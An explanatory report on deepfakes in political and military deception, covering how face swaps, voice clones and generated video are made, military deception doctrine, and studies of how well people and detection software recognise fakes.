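# Deepfakes in political and military deception: how well they can be detected and what effect they have had

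## What a deepfake is and what it takes to deceive with one

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show something that did not happen. Making and publishing one does not guarantee that it will deceive anyone. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers reportedly planted a deepfake video on Ukrainian websites that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky urging the country to surrender. Zelensky rebutted it very quickly and Ukrainians ridiculed its poor picture and sound, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a bulletin from a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

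Some definitions of "deepfake" blur that difference. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, a 2023 information sheet from the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, applies the word to any media created or edited with machine learning. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), also requires the media to be capable of giving a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. The surrender video might not qualify under that stricter definition. The looser definition is better for judging reports of deception because it leaves open whether the clip fooled anybody.

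### How the main kinds are made

In a face swap, the forger replaces the face in a real video with somebody else's, keeping the original head movements, expressions and soundtrack. The classic method uses two neural networks. An encoder compresses each picture of a face into a short numerical code that represents features such as pose and expression. A decoder, trained on many pictures of the person whose face the forger wants, rebuilds that person's face from the code. The software finds the face in every frame, aligns and crops it, generates the replacement and pastes it back. The last stage is to blend the edges, match the colours and re-encode the file. Gazis and colleagues note that this stage often hides the obvious traces and leaves only subtler statistical ones for an analyst to find. Early systems needed fresh training for each new person. *Why Fake?* (2026), a paper on deepfake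 detectors, describes how later systems became able to swap faces that were not in their training data.

In lip-syncing, the forger takes real footage of a person talking and redraws only the region around the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, leaving the room, clothes and gestures unchanged. Portrait animation needs only a still photograph, which software animates to match either a soundtrack or another person's filmed movements.

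A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The user supplies a reference recording and a text, and the program reads the text aloud in that voice. Other systems convert one person's speech into another's voice. In 2023 the three US agencies were already describing tools that needed only a few seconds of reference audio. A clone can be used alone, as a phone call or a supposedly leaked recording, or as the soundtrack for a lip-synced video. Either the picture or the sound can therefore be fake on its own, and someone who examines only the picture can miss the forgery. Among suspected British cases, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) counted 26 with AI elements in the picture alone and 21 with AI elements in a video's audio.

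Fully generated video needs no footage of the event. The user types a description and a model produces the scene. Most current systems are diffusion models, which learn in training to undo the gradual addition of noise to real images. To make something new, they start from noise and remove it step by step. Gazis and colleagues see this as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events, since the forger no longer needs a real person to impersonate. Still images can also fabricate events. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread across the internet.

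A forger can also insert an invented figure or object into real footage. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for video misinformation, includes such clips made with the video generator Seedance 2.0. The researchers confirmed that two leading AI models could not spot the manipulation in any of the AI-made samples just by looking at the video. Because samples had to pass this test to be included, the benchmark doesn't show how often such insertions escape notice, but it does show that it was feasible to produce examples by hand that the two models could not detect visually.

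New deepfake tools quickly replace older ones. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) made about 380,000 fake clips from recordings of 496 consenting volunteers, using eleven video methods and four voice-cloning programs. Only three of those fifteen tools predate 2025. Any figure for how well people or software recognise deepfakes therefore applies to the tools of a particular year.

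### Fakes made without AI

Much false footage involves no AI. A cheapfake is a recording falsified by ordinary editing, such as cutting it, slowing it down or replacing its sound. In August 2020, for example, somebody slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake*. The three US agencies warn that such fakes can often work as well as technically sophisticated ones.

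Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) and used it more broadly than this report does, to include lookalikes and real footage put into a false context. This report treats the last of these separately as miscaptioned footage, meaning a genuine recording presented with a false place, date or description. The file itself is unaltered, so software that looks for traces of synthesis or editing will find none. Fact-checkers can instead expose the falsehood by tracing the clip's history. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced a video of explosions "in Tel Aviv" to a warehouse fire in China in 2015. People had already shared the same clip with a false caption after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and had passed it off as Tel Aviv in October 2024.

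Miscaptioned footage can outnumber deepfakes. An Israeli study of 592 fact-checks from the June 2025 war with Iran found that over 70% of the false content was real material taken out of context and about a fifth was AI-made, according to The Jerusalem Post. A report that "fake videos" flooded a conflict may therefore have little to do with AI. A clip that combines both methods, such as old footage with a cloned voice laid over it, counts as a deepfake because AI made the false part.

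### See, think, do

Soldiers distinguished a trick from its result long before deepfakes existed. *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on deception for all the US services, defines deceiving as misleading an adversary's decision makers so that they do something, or fail to do something, that helps one's own mission. Planners using the manual ask whether the target sees the deceptive event, whether the target concludes that the observations are valid, and what the target then does or does not do. The manual's diagram of this method includes the rule "Target must act, not just think."

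Planners use the same split to grade a deception afterwards. "Measures of performance" cover everything up to the delivery of the false information to the target, and "measures of effectiveness" cover the change in what the target thinks and the action that results. A deception can deliver its false information perfectly without changing what the target thinks or does. The manual also judges a deception by its contribution to the mission, so one that makes the enemy act as intended may still not count as a success.

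The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) explains that a deception unfolds in the order see, think, do, but planners design it in reverse. In its example, a commander needs the enemy to hold its reserve in place from the third to the sixth day to give the main attack an advantage. The planners identify the officer who controls the reserve and decide that this officer must think there is no immediate threat. For that, the officer must see no forces gathering near the defensive line, so the attackers camouflage their tanks. Planners could also use a deepfake as something for the target to see, but before anyone makes it they have to answer the harder questions of whom to deceive, what that person must do and what they must think.

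The doctrine also helps explain why a target may see a fake and disregard it. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls the routes by which information reaches a decision maker "conduits", and advises that deception generally gets harder as the target has more of them with which to check the real situation. The manual also says that it is easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. The Allies exploited this before D-Day, when Hitler and his advisers already expected the landing near Calais. The Zelensky video faced both problems. It required Ukrainians to accept an abrupt reversal, and the real president could go on camera to contradict it, providing a "competing observable", which is anything the target can see that contradicts the deceiver's story.

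These manuals give planners guidance and historical examples, but they don't measure how often deception works. They are also harder for outsiders to apply, because a planner knows what the target is supposed to do, but an outsider reading about a deepfake usually has to guess. Some deceptions can work even if the target doesn't believe them. The manuals describe "ambiguity-increasing" deception, which gives the target several plausible stories so that it hesitates or spreads its forces. A fake order could delay a commander by an hour by creating doubt about which orders are real, even if the commander never accepts it.

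### From clip to outcome

To judge a report from outside, it helps to split the doctrine's "see" into smaller parts and put the effect on the mission at the end, which gives six steps. The table applies them to an invented example, a fake video in which a general orders a brigade to retreat.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone makes the clip | Analysts find the unaltered original, or clear traces of synthesis |
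| 2. The clip circulates | Copies and view counts on named channels |
| 3. It reaches the target | The brigade's commander or soldiers received it |
| 4. The target believes it | Messages from that hour show that they took the order as real, or could not tell |
| 5. The target acts | The brigade moves, and its log gives the video as the reason |
| 6. The action changes the outcome | The enemy takes ground that it would not otherwise have taken |

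The target is the person or group whose decision the deceiver wants to change. It may be a few million voters or a single official, whom a clip can reach by telephone without circulating at all. Reach therefore means who saw or heard a recording as well as how many people did. A deception has an operational effect if it changed what the target did and that change mattered to the outcome. This requires both the fifth and sixth steps.

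Evidence for a later step in a deception is usually evidence for the earlier steps too. If we know from a brigade's log that it retreated because of a video, we also know that the video reached the brigade. Evidence for an early step doesn't establish the later ones, but news stories often treat it as if it did. Suppose a fact-checker finds that a fake clip of a candidate withdrawing from a race has had three million views, and a newspaper reports that a deepfake has misled three million voters. The fact-checker has shown only that the clip circulated. Some viewers may live abroad or have watched twice, and others may have watched because they found it funny.

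If a survey found that a fifth of the people who saw a clip thought it genuine, that would not show that the clip swung the election. Belief is stronger evidence of an effect than a view count, but the people who believed the clip may already have supported the rival of the candidate it targeted, in which case it changed no votes.

The last step is the easiest to assume, but it is the hardest to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the fake. Suppose a mayor closes a bridge after a call from a cloned voice, but floodwater would have shut it within minutes anyway. The call deceived the mayor into acting, but it made almost no difference to the traffic.

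OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, makes such a claim about the surrender video. Its two-sentence summary, marked as AI-generated, states that the incident "caused panic" but doesn't identify anyone who panicked. DFRLab and Fortune (2022), both writing within a day of the clip's appearance, reported that it was met with ridicule.

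### How accuracy is measured

Of the steps that determine whether a deepfake deceives people, researchers can test detection most directly. They collect recordings whose origin they know, show them to people or run them through software, and count the mistakes. A detector is software that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags every recording that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real recordings that it flags.

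Suppose a newsroom tests a detector on 50 fakes and 200 real clips. The detector flags 40 of the fakes and 10 of the real clips, so its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the newsroom lowers the threshold, the detector might catch 45 fakes but also flag 30 real clips, for rates of 90% and 15%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because a program that called every clip fake would have a true-positive rate of 100%.

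Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random real recording. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Even a detector with a high AUC can do badly in use if its threshold does not suit the material.

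The base rate is the share of fakes among the recordings being checked. The newsroom set it at 20% for its trial (50 of 250), but it may be far lower among the clips that arrive during a war or a campaign. A change in the base rate changes the chance that a flagged clip is really a fake. It does not by itself change the true-positive rate, which is measured only on fakes, or the false-alarm rate, which is measured only on real recordings.

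## How well people recognise fake video and cloned voices

The usual summary of research up to 2024 is that people do little better than guess. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The papers covered AI-written text as well as recordings.

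| Medium | Accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

The preprint was titled *As good as chance*, and every confidence interval (the range in which the true average probably lies) includes 50%. But the intervals are wide. The one for audio is based on only eight results and is consistent with listeners doing worse than chance or fairly well.

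In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that people did much better with speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In their first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated. They were right 57% of the time with only a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with video and sound. The voice and the picture helped them far more than the words did. In a later experiment, participants recognised 83% of the deepfakes voiced by human actors, but only 72% of those with synthetic speech.

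### Missing fakes and doubting real recordings

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two duty officers each judge 100 recorded orders, 50 genuine and 50 fake. The first is trusting and rejects only 10 fakes and 5 genuine orders. The second is suspicious and rejects 45 fakes, but also 40 genuine orders. Both are right 55 times out of 100, but the first would obey 40 fake orders and the second would ignore 40 genuine ones.

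Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, from bias, a tendency to favour one answer. The two officers have opposite biases but equally poor sensitivity, since each rejects fakes only 10 percentage points more often than genuine orders. Their accuracy would also change with the share of orders that are fake, even if they judged orders in the same way. If only 10 orders in 1,000 were fake, the trusting officer would be right about 89% of the time and the suspicious one about 21%.

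People, like software, are therefore better judged by their true-positive and false-alarm rates.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were the same person. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, but rarely when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. In a second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI.

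The 80% figure is more relevant to an impersonated phone call, because an officer who answers is likely to wonder who is calling before wondering whether the caller is a machine. But these listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and an officer who has worked with a general for years may notice more.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that people were even worse at spotting clones. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. When another 50 listeners heard the same clips mixed with other synthetic voices, the figures were 70% and 72%.

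Editing may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all their recordings, real and cloned. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in, and the six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real, with audible mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Their listeners also did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, though the average clip lasted only about five seconds. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going.

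Convincing fakes also made listeners more likely to mistake real voices for synthetic ones. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real voices in two experiments. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, which were easier to spot, but only 62% when the others were clones.

### Video from recent generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of political-looking video made with current tools. They took real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make matching scenes. Viewers watched five seconds of each clip without sound and recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, which contain more face swaps and animated talking heads. Their accuracy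 on real clips was about the same in all three collections.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. Viewers called 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been flagging clips at random, they would also have flagged about 24% of the fake ones, but they flagged more than twice that share.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise generated video of war, disaster and other emergencies. Nine generators each continued the first frame of a real video, and 20 reviewers labelled the results real, generated or uncertain. The reviewers recognised 60.3% of the generated clips overall, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, both commercial products. All five people who judged them labelled 633 of the 16,038 generated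 clips (about 4%) as real. Even at that low rate, a forger can make many versions and publish the best one.

Two other studies used less political material. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking, made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 viewers on films, historical footage and landscapes. The viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image, compared with 43% of those Veo 3 made from a text description. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) judged clips of named people instead, and did about as well as those who watched Trump and Biden.

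| Study | Material | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Named people | 73% | 12% |
| Groh and colleagues | Trump and Biden, with synthetic voices | 72% | 14% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 37% |
| Liang and colleagues | Wars, disasters and emergencies | 60% | 23% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Public speaking, silent | 53% | 24% |
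| Sarfraz and colleagues | Text-to-video clips only, silent | 43% | 36% |

The rows differ in generator, subject and sound all at once, so they can't show which of these matters most. But in every row, people flagged fakes more often than real recordings and missed more than a quarter of the fakes.

People are also poor judges of their own skill. In Xue and colleagues' study, the weakest quarter of viewers expected to get 59% of the clips right but got 45%, while the best quarter expected 64% and got 82%. A witness's certainty that a video was genuine is therefore fairly weak evidence that it was.

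### Why visible flaws are losing their value

The popular advice to spot deepfakes by looking at the hands, the blinking and the lips came from real flaws. Early face-swapping programs were trained on photographs, in which people seldom have their eyes shut, so the faces they made blinked too little. Early image generators often drew extra fingers. In lip-synced videos, the mouth may not quite fit the sounds.

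A flaw is evidence of a fake only while it is more common in fakes than in real recordings. For example, if 60% of fakes but only 5% of real videos had odd-looking hands, odd hands would be a good reason for suspicion. If better generators cut the share among fakes to 10%, and poor copies raised the share among real videos to 10%, odd hands would no longer help distinguish the two.

Generators are making fakes harder for people to recognise. The fully generated clips in *DF26* were harder to recognise than the face swaps and talking heads. The reviewers of crisis footage caught 68.6% of clips from generators with freely available code, but only 52.9% of clips from commercial generators.

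Compression affects both figures. When somebody uploads or forwards a video, the software usually shrinks the file by discarding the fine detail that would show the seam around a swapped face or a slightly wrong tooth. Heavy compression also smears fingers, blurs mouths and makes movement jerky in genuine footage. Groh and colleagues note that blurry, dark or grainy clips were among the harder ones to judge in an earlier test of face swaps. Liang and colleagues simulated how social media degrades video, but they tested software rather than people on the degraded clips, so their results don't show how much worse viewers would do.

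A flaw that no camera could produce, such as one face melting into another, is still good evidence that a video is fake. The absence of flaws proves very little, and ambiguous flaws can mislead, as when people dismissed a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu because he seemed to have six fingers. Some popular clues may never have worked. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study mentioned relying on background noise 79 times, but the researchers found no sign that it affected the listeners' accuracy.

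### What context adds

Knowing the speaker seems to help people recognise fakes. The two highest rows in the table involve named people, and viewers could compare what they saw with what they already knew about them. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), also lists familiarity with the subject as an influence on detection.

The content of a speech seems to be a weaker guide, since people judging transcripts were right 57% of the time. They tend to ask whether the words sound like something the speaker would say, and this test fails when a politician says something surprising or a forger writes something typical. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, the real video that participants most often got wrong showed Barack Obama talking to Dmitri Medvedev, then Russia's president, near a microphone that neither knew was on. The deepfake that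 fooled them most often showed Trump saying he had phenomenal respect for women.

The setting can mislead as well. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers recognised only about 48% of the real landscape footage as real.

Most of these tests didn't tell viewers where a clip had appeared. Groh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making the source more prominent didn't help people spot fabricated stories or manipulated images, though the evidence on headlines is mixed. A source is more useful when it gives people something to check. Several cameras will have filmed a real press conference, so a clip of one is suspicious if no other footage exists. A supposedly leaked phone call can't be checked this way.

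### Training and warnings

Training improves discrimination if people catch more fakes without doubting more real recordings. If both rates rise together, it has mostly made them suspicious.

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of several short lessons, including written tips, visual examples, a game, and practice with feedback. The lessons improved people's ability to tell fakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in the real images. The study used only still images, however, which viewers can inspect for as long as they like.

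The evidence for video is weaker. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same 40 again. The share of fakes they missed fell from 49% to 39%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at about 25%. This looks like better discrimination, but participants may have remembered some answers, and the researchers didn't test them on new videos. On the second viewing, participants still got about a third of the videos wrong, and they reversed 18% of the judgments they had first got right.

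Reviews are lukewarm about efforts to help people detect deepfakes. Diel and colleagues put accuracy at 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve it, but the methods included help from AI and artificially exaggerated fakes as well as training. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy for deepfake faces and advised caution about its practical value. Somoray and colleagues call the results of such efforts mixed.

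Reminding people that fakes exist seems to help less. When Groh and colleagues showed some participants an obvious deepfake first, correct suspicion of later fakes rose by 7.4 percentage points and false suspicion of real speeches rose by 6.3. The statistical evidence was weaker for the first increase. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, those who had watched clearly labelled AI videos doubted the real videos that followed more. A government that warns its soldiers to expect a fake surrender order may therefore make them slower to believe a real order.

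### From the laboratory to a phone in a crisis

The biggest difference between these tests and ordinary life is that the participants usually knew they were looking for fakes. Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. These participants voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the deepfake videos, whereas people the team had asked directly recognised 72% of fakes with the same kind of synthetic voice. When there was only audio, participants voiced suspicion of 13.0% of the fakes and 8.6% of the real recordings. Some may have had doubts they didn't write down, but tests with a "real or fake?" question probably overstate how many fakes people would notice unprompted. They also overstate false alarms, since participants in this experiment voiced suspicion of only 6% of the real videos.

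Sarfraz and colleagues let viewers replay each clip as often as they liked, but a frightened person scrolling through a phone is unlikely to do that. Paying less attention should also make fakes harder to notice, as should a small screen or a badly compressed copy.

Other features of laboratory tests make fakes harder to recognise than they are in real life. Many of the video tests had no sound, although sound had greatly helped people judge the political speeches. The voices usually belonged to strangers. Researchers often discarded poor fakes before the test, although a competent forger would do that too. Most importantly, participants had to decide from the clip alone, while a soldier who receives a strange order can often call someone to check it.

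Tests also contain a far higher proportion of fakes than most people encounter. Groh and colleagues checked whether this matters by making either 20% or 80% of the speeches fake, without telling participants which. Accuracy on the fakes was 5.8 percentage points lower when fakes were common, so the proportion seems to have a fairly small effect on how people judge each clip.

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* tested whether crowds can identify fake videos, using ten judgments on each of 96 videos. Pooling the judgments made the verdicts more consistent, but it did not correct the verdicts on fakes that most people had missed. A vote gives no extra weight to a viewer who recognises the room or was there that day, whereas on social media that viewer can tell everyone else.

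## How accurate detection software is on real political clips

Software can measure traces in a recording that no viewer would notice. Developers often report AUCs above 0.9 for their detectors, but mostly on fakes that researchers made for testing. On clips that people have shared, many of the same programs do little better than chance, although the best commercial tools detect fake audio fairly well.

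### How video detectors work

Most video detectors pick a few frames, often between 8 and 16, and shrink them to a standard size. They then pass each frame through an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called features. Developers usually use an existing encoder such as CLIP, which learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures to give similar features to similar images.

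Next, the software averages the features of all the frames into a single list, *e*, and computes a score:

score = *w* · *e* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature, and *b* is a constant. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. In training, it adjusts *w* and *b* until labelled fakes tend to score higher than labelled real clips. It then flags a clip as fake if the score reaches a threshold. In *CivicBench*, a test of detectors on political video, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that 5% of real clips would be flagged, because a fact-checker has time to follow up only a few false alarms.

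Averaging discards the order of the frames, so other detectors measure how the features change from one frame to the next. Each frame of a generated video may look right on its own while a face or background shifts unnaturally between frames.

Some detectors use the file's compression data instead. To save space, video software stores most frames as changes from the previous one. For each small block of the picture, it records a motion vector pointing to the best-matching block in the previous frame. These detectors look for patterns in the vectors that differ between filmed and generated movement.

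A user can also upload a clip to a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, and ask whether the clip is fake. Some developers train such models further for this task. The models can explain their verdicts, but the explanations are not very trustworthy. When Liang and colleagues asked Gemini to rate five aspects of each clip, it gave all five the same score in 55% of its answers.

### How audio detectors work

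A digital sound recording is a series of measurements of air pressure, often 16,000 per second for speech. One kind of detector converts these measurements into spectral features. It cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. Synthetic speech may have too little variation at some pitches, or move from one sound to the next in a way that human speech does not. A classifier learns such patterns from labelled examples. Some detectors skip the conversion and learn directly from the pressure measurements.

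Newer audio detectors often build on a pretrained speech model such as XLS-R, which was trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech in many languages. The model turns each moment of speech into features, and the detector averages and scores them much as a video detector does. Many audio detectors judge only about four seconds at a time, so a user has to split up a longer recording and combine the results.

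### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar recordings

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the real recordings in its training examples. That may be a trace of synthesis or an accident of how researchers collected the files. Liang and colleagues found a clear case of the second in Skyra, an AI model trained to detect generated video. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture. One version caught 34% of the fakes from a particular generator when their lengths varied, but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds.

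To find out why, the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on fakes and on real clips, for which guessing would give 50%. Skyra's score across the whole test fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, so much of its apparent skill had come from the times. In the data that Skyra's developers had released, a final time of exactly five seconds was correlated with one of the two labels.

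Detectors may miss fakes from a new generator because it may not leave the traces they have learned. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) compared successive versions of a detector made by their company, BitMind. They tested every version on the same videos, from generators that were missing from the oldest version's training data. AUC rose from 0.864 with the oldest version to 0.936 with the newest. The newer versions may have trained on fakes from those generators, so the result shows the value of fresh training data rather than an ability to recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators.

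Re-encoding a recording, whether real or fake, removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on and adds new patterns. The AUC of BitMind's detector for still images fell from 0.936 on original files to 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Background noise and music can also hide the traces of synthesis in sound recordings.

Telephone sound combines these problems. A conventional phone line carries pitches from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, while a file with 16,000 measurements per second can hold pitches up to 8,000 hertz. A detector trained to look for traces of fakery in the higher pitches will find none in a recorded call. The phone system also compresses the voice, which can make a real caller sound slightly synthetic.

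### From test collections to circulating clips

The best-known measure of the gap comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,036 videos and 1,820 sound recordings that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. Just under half of the videos and about two-fifths of the recordings were fake. The researchers ran three open-source detectors on the videos and three on the recordings, and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on the data their developers had used.

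| AUC | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-source detectors on their original test data (average) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| The same detectors on circulating clips (average) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Best open-source detector after retraining on circulating clips | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Best commercial detector on circulating clips | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Chandra and colleagues report falls of 50% for video and 48% for audio, but don't state a formula. Dividing the fall in the average score by the original average gives 48% for audio but only 41% for video, so the widely repeated 50% doesn't match their table. Such percentages also understate the loss, because random guessing would score 0.5 rather than zero. Measured from 0.5, the video detectors lost about 89% of their advantage over chance and the audio detectors about 97%.

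Retraining the detectors recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that old training data was a bigger problem than bad design. For example, two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After they were retrained on a collection that included such clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

The collection is probably harder for detectors than typical online video, since people often submitted clips they couldn't judge themselves. It also excludes videos without realistic faces, so the results don't cover fabricated explosions or missile strikes. Among the remaining videos, detectors were 31% less accurate when a forger had altered only some of the faces.

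BitMind's detector later did slightly better than the best commercial tool on the same videos, with an AUC of 0.822. But when Miyachi and Uys set the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, the detector caught 24% of the fakes. A newsroom that checks hundreds of genuine clips a day might need a false-alarm rate that low, and it would then miss about three-quarters of fakes like these.

### Academic, government, free and paid tools

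Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of suspected fakes, mostly about American politics, that had circulated since 2018. More than four-fifths of the videos were fake. They ran the detectors on their default settings and tested only the visuals.

| Type of tool | Number tested on video | AUC on video |
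|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 12 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Detectors from a US government programme | 3 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Commercial detectors | 3 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Paid general-purpose AI models | 4 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Free general-purpose AI models | 6 | 0.27–0.52 |

GPT-5 had the highest AUC, at 0.853. One commercial detector did worse than chance. The three government detectors came from a research programme that had already ended, and were built for an older type of generated image. At the standard threshold, two of them missed at least 97% of the fake videos.

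Accuracy is a poor measure of detection here because most of the videos were fake. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model, labelled every video fake and was right 81.5% of the time. None of the three commercial tools was that accurate, although two of them separated real videos from fake ones better than chance (an AUC above 0.5).

Those two tools also made opposite mistakes. Hive Moderation missed 66% of the fakes, and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten of the real videos. These results contradict Lin and colleagues' own discussion, which describes Hive as prone to calling real videos fake. AI or Not missed only 17% of the fakes but must have wrongly flagged more than half of the real videos. These false-alarm rates are rough because the test included only about 30 real videos.

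GPT-5's lead may not carry over to a clip that appeared an hour ago, which no one has fact-checked yet. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models did well partly because they can look things up online. Many of these fakes were also famous, so the models' training data could have included fact-checks of them.

Tools did better on still images from the same database. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.966, and three commercial image detectors scored at least 0.95.

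### Footage of crises and politicians

The political database contains few clips from the latest generators. Liang and colleagues partly filled that gap in 2026 with a collection of generated crisis footage, on which they tested 19 detectors: seven conventional ones, ten general-purpose AI models and two AI models with extra training in detection.

The conventional detectors had scored AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 in earlier published tests. On the crisis footage, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, they caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes. Their ranking also changed, so the detector with the best published score was not necessarily the best one for this footage.

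Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the general-purpose models, but slightly worse than the human reviewers. It caught just over half of the fakes and wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the real clips. GPT-5.5 flagged under 5% of the fakes and under 1% of the real clips. When it gave a numerical rating instead of a verdict, its AUC was 0.62, so it had picked up some differences between real and fake clips that its verdicts did not reflect.

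Software also did poorly on the fakes that people most needed help spotting. Gemini caught 34% of the 633 fakes that all five reviewers had taken for real, compared with 50% for a similar mix of clips from the whole collection.

Detection also depended on how the forger made the clip. The two models with extra training caught an average of 71% of the fakes that one generator made from a written description alone, 43% when the generator also started from a real frame of the event, and 28% when it had both the first and last frames. A fake video made from a genuine news photograph may therefore be harder to catch than one that is entirely invented.

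Liang and colleagues then simulated what happens when people share a video. They compressed the clips, halved the width and height, cut the frame rate and added a news badge. The share of fakes that the specially trained models caught fell from 46% to 1.4%. Adding the badge to compressed clips cut the share from 30% to 14%, although it left the scene unchanged.

Lin and colleagues found much smaller effects when they compressed, blurred and rotated the clips in the political database. Social media sites had already processed those clips, so the extra changes may have made little difference. Many of the detectors were also already so inaccurate that their accuracy could not fall much further.

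*CivicBench* comes closest to a test of recent fakes of politicians. Cakiroglu and colleagues used eight freely available generators to make 10,800 clips of invented politicians in settings such as speeches and briefings. They compared these with 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Before the test, they trained most of the detectors on a collection of generated video that did not focus on politics.

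Six previously published detectors had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best caught 36% of the fakes and the worst caught 1%. The two that scored below 0.5 were partly responding to frame rate, which varied more among the real clips than among the generated ones. When the real clips were limited to those with a frame rate matching the generated ones, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.81.

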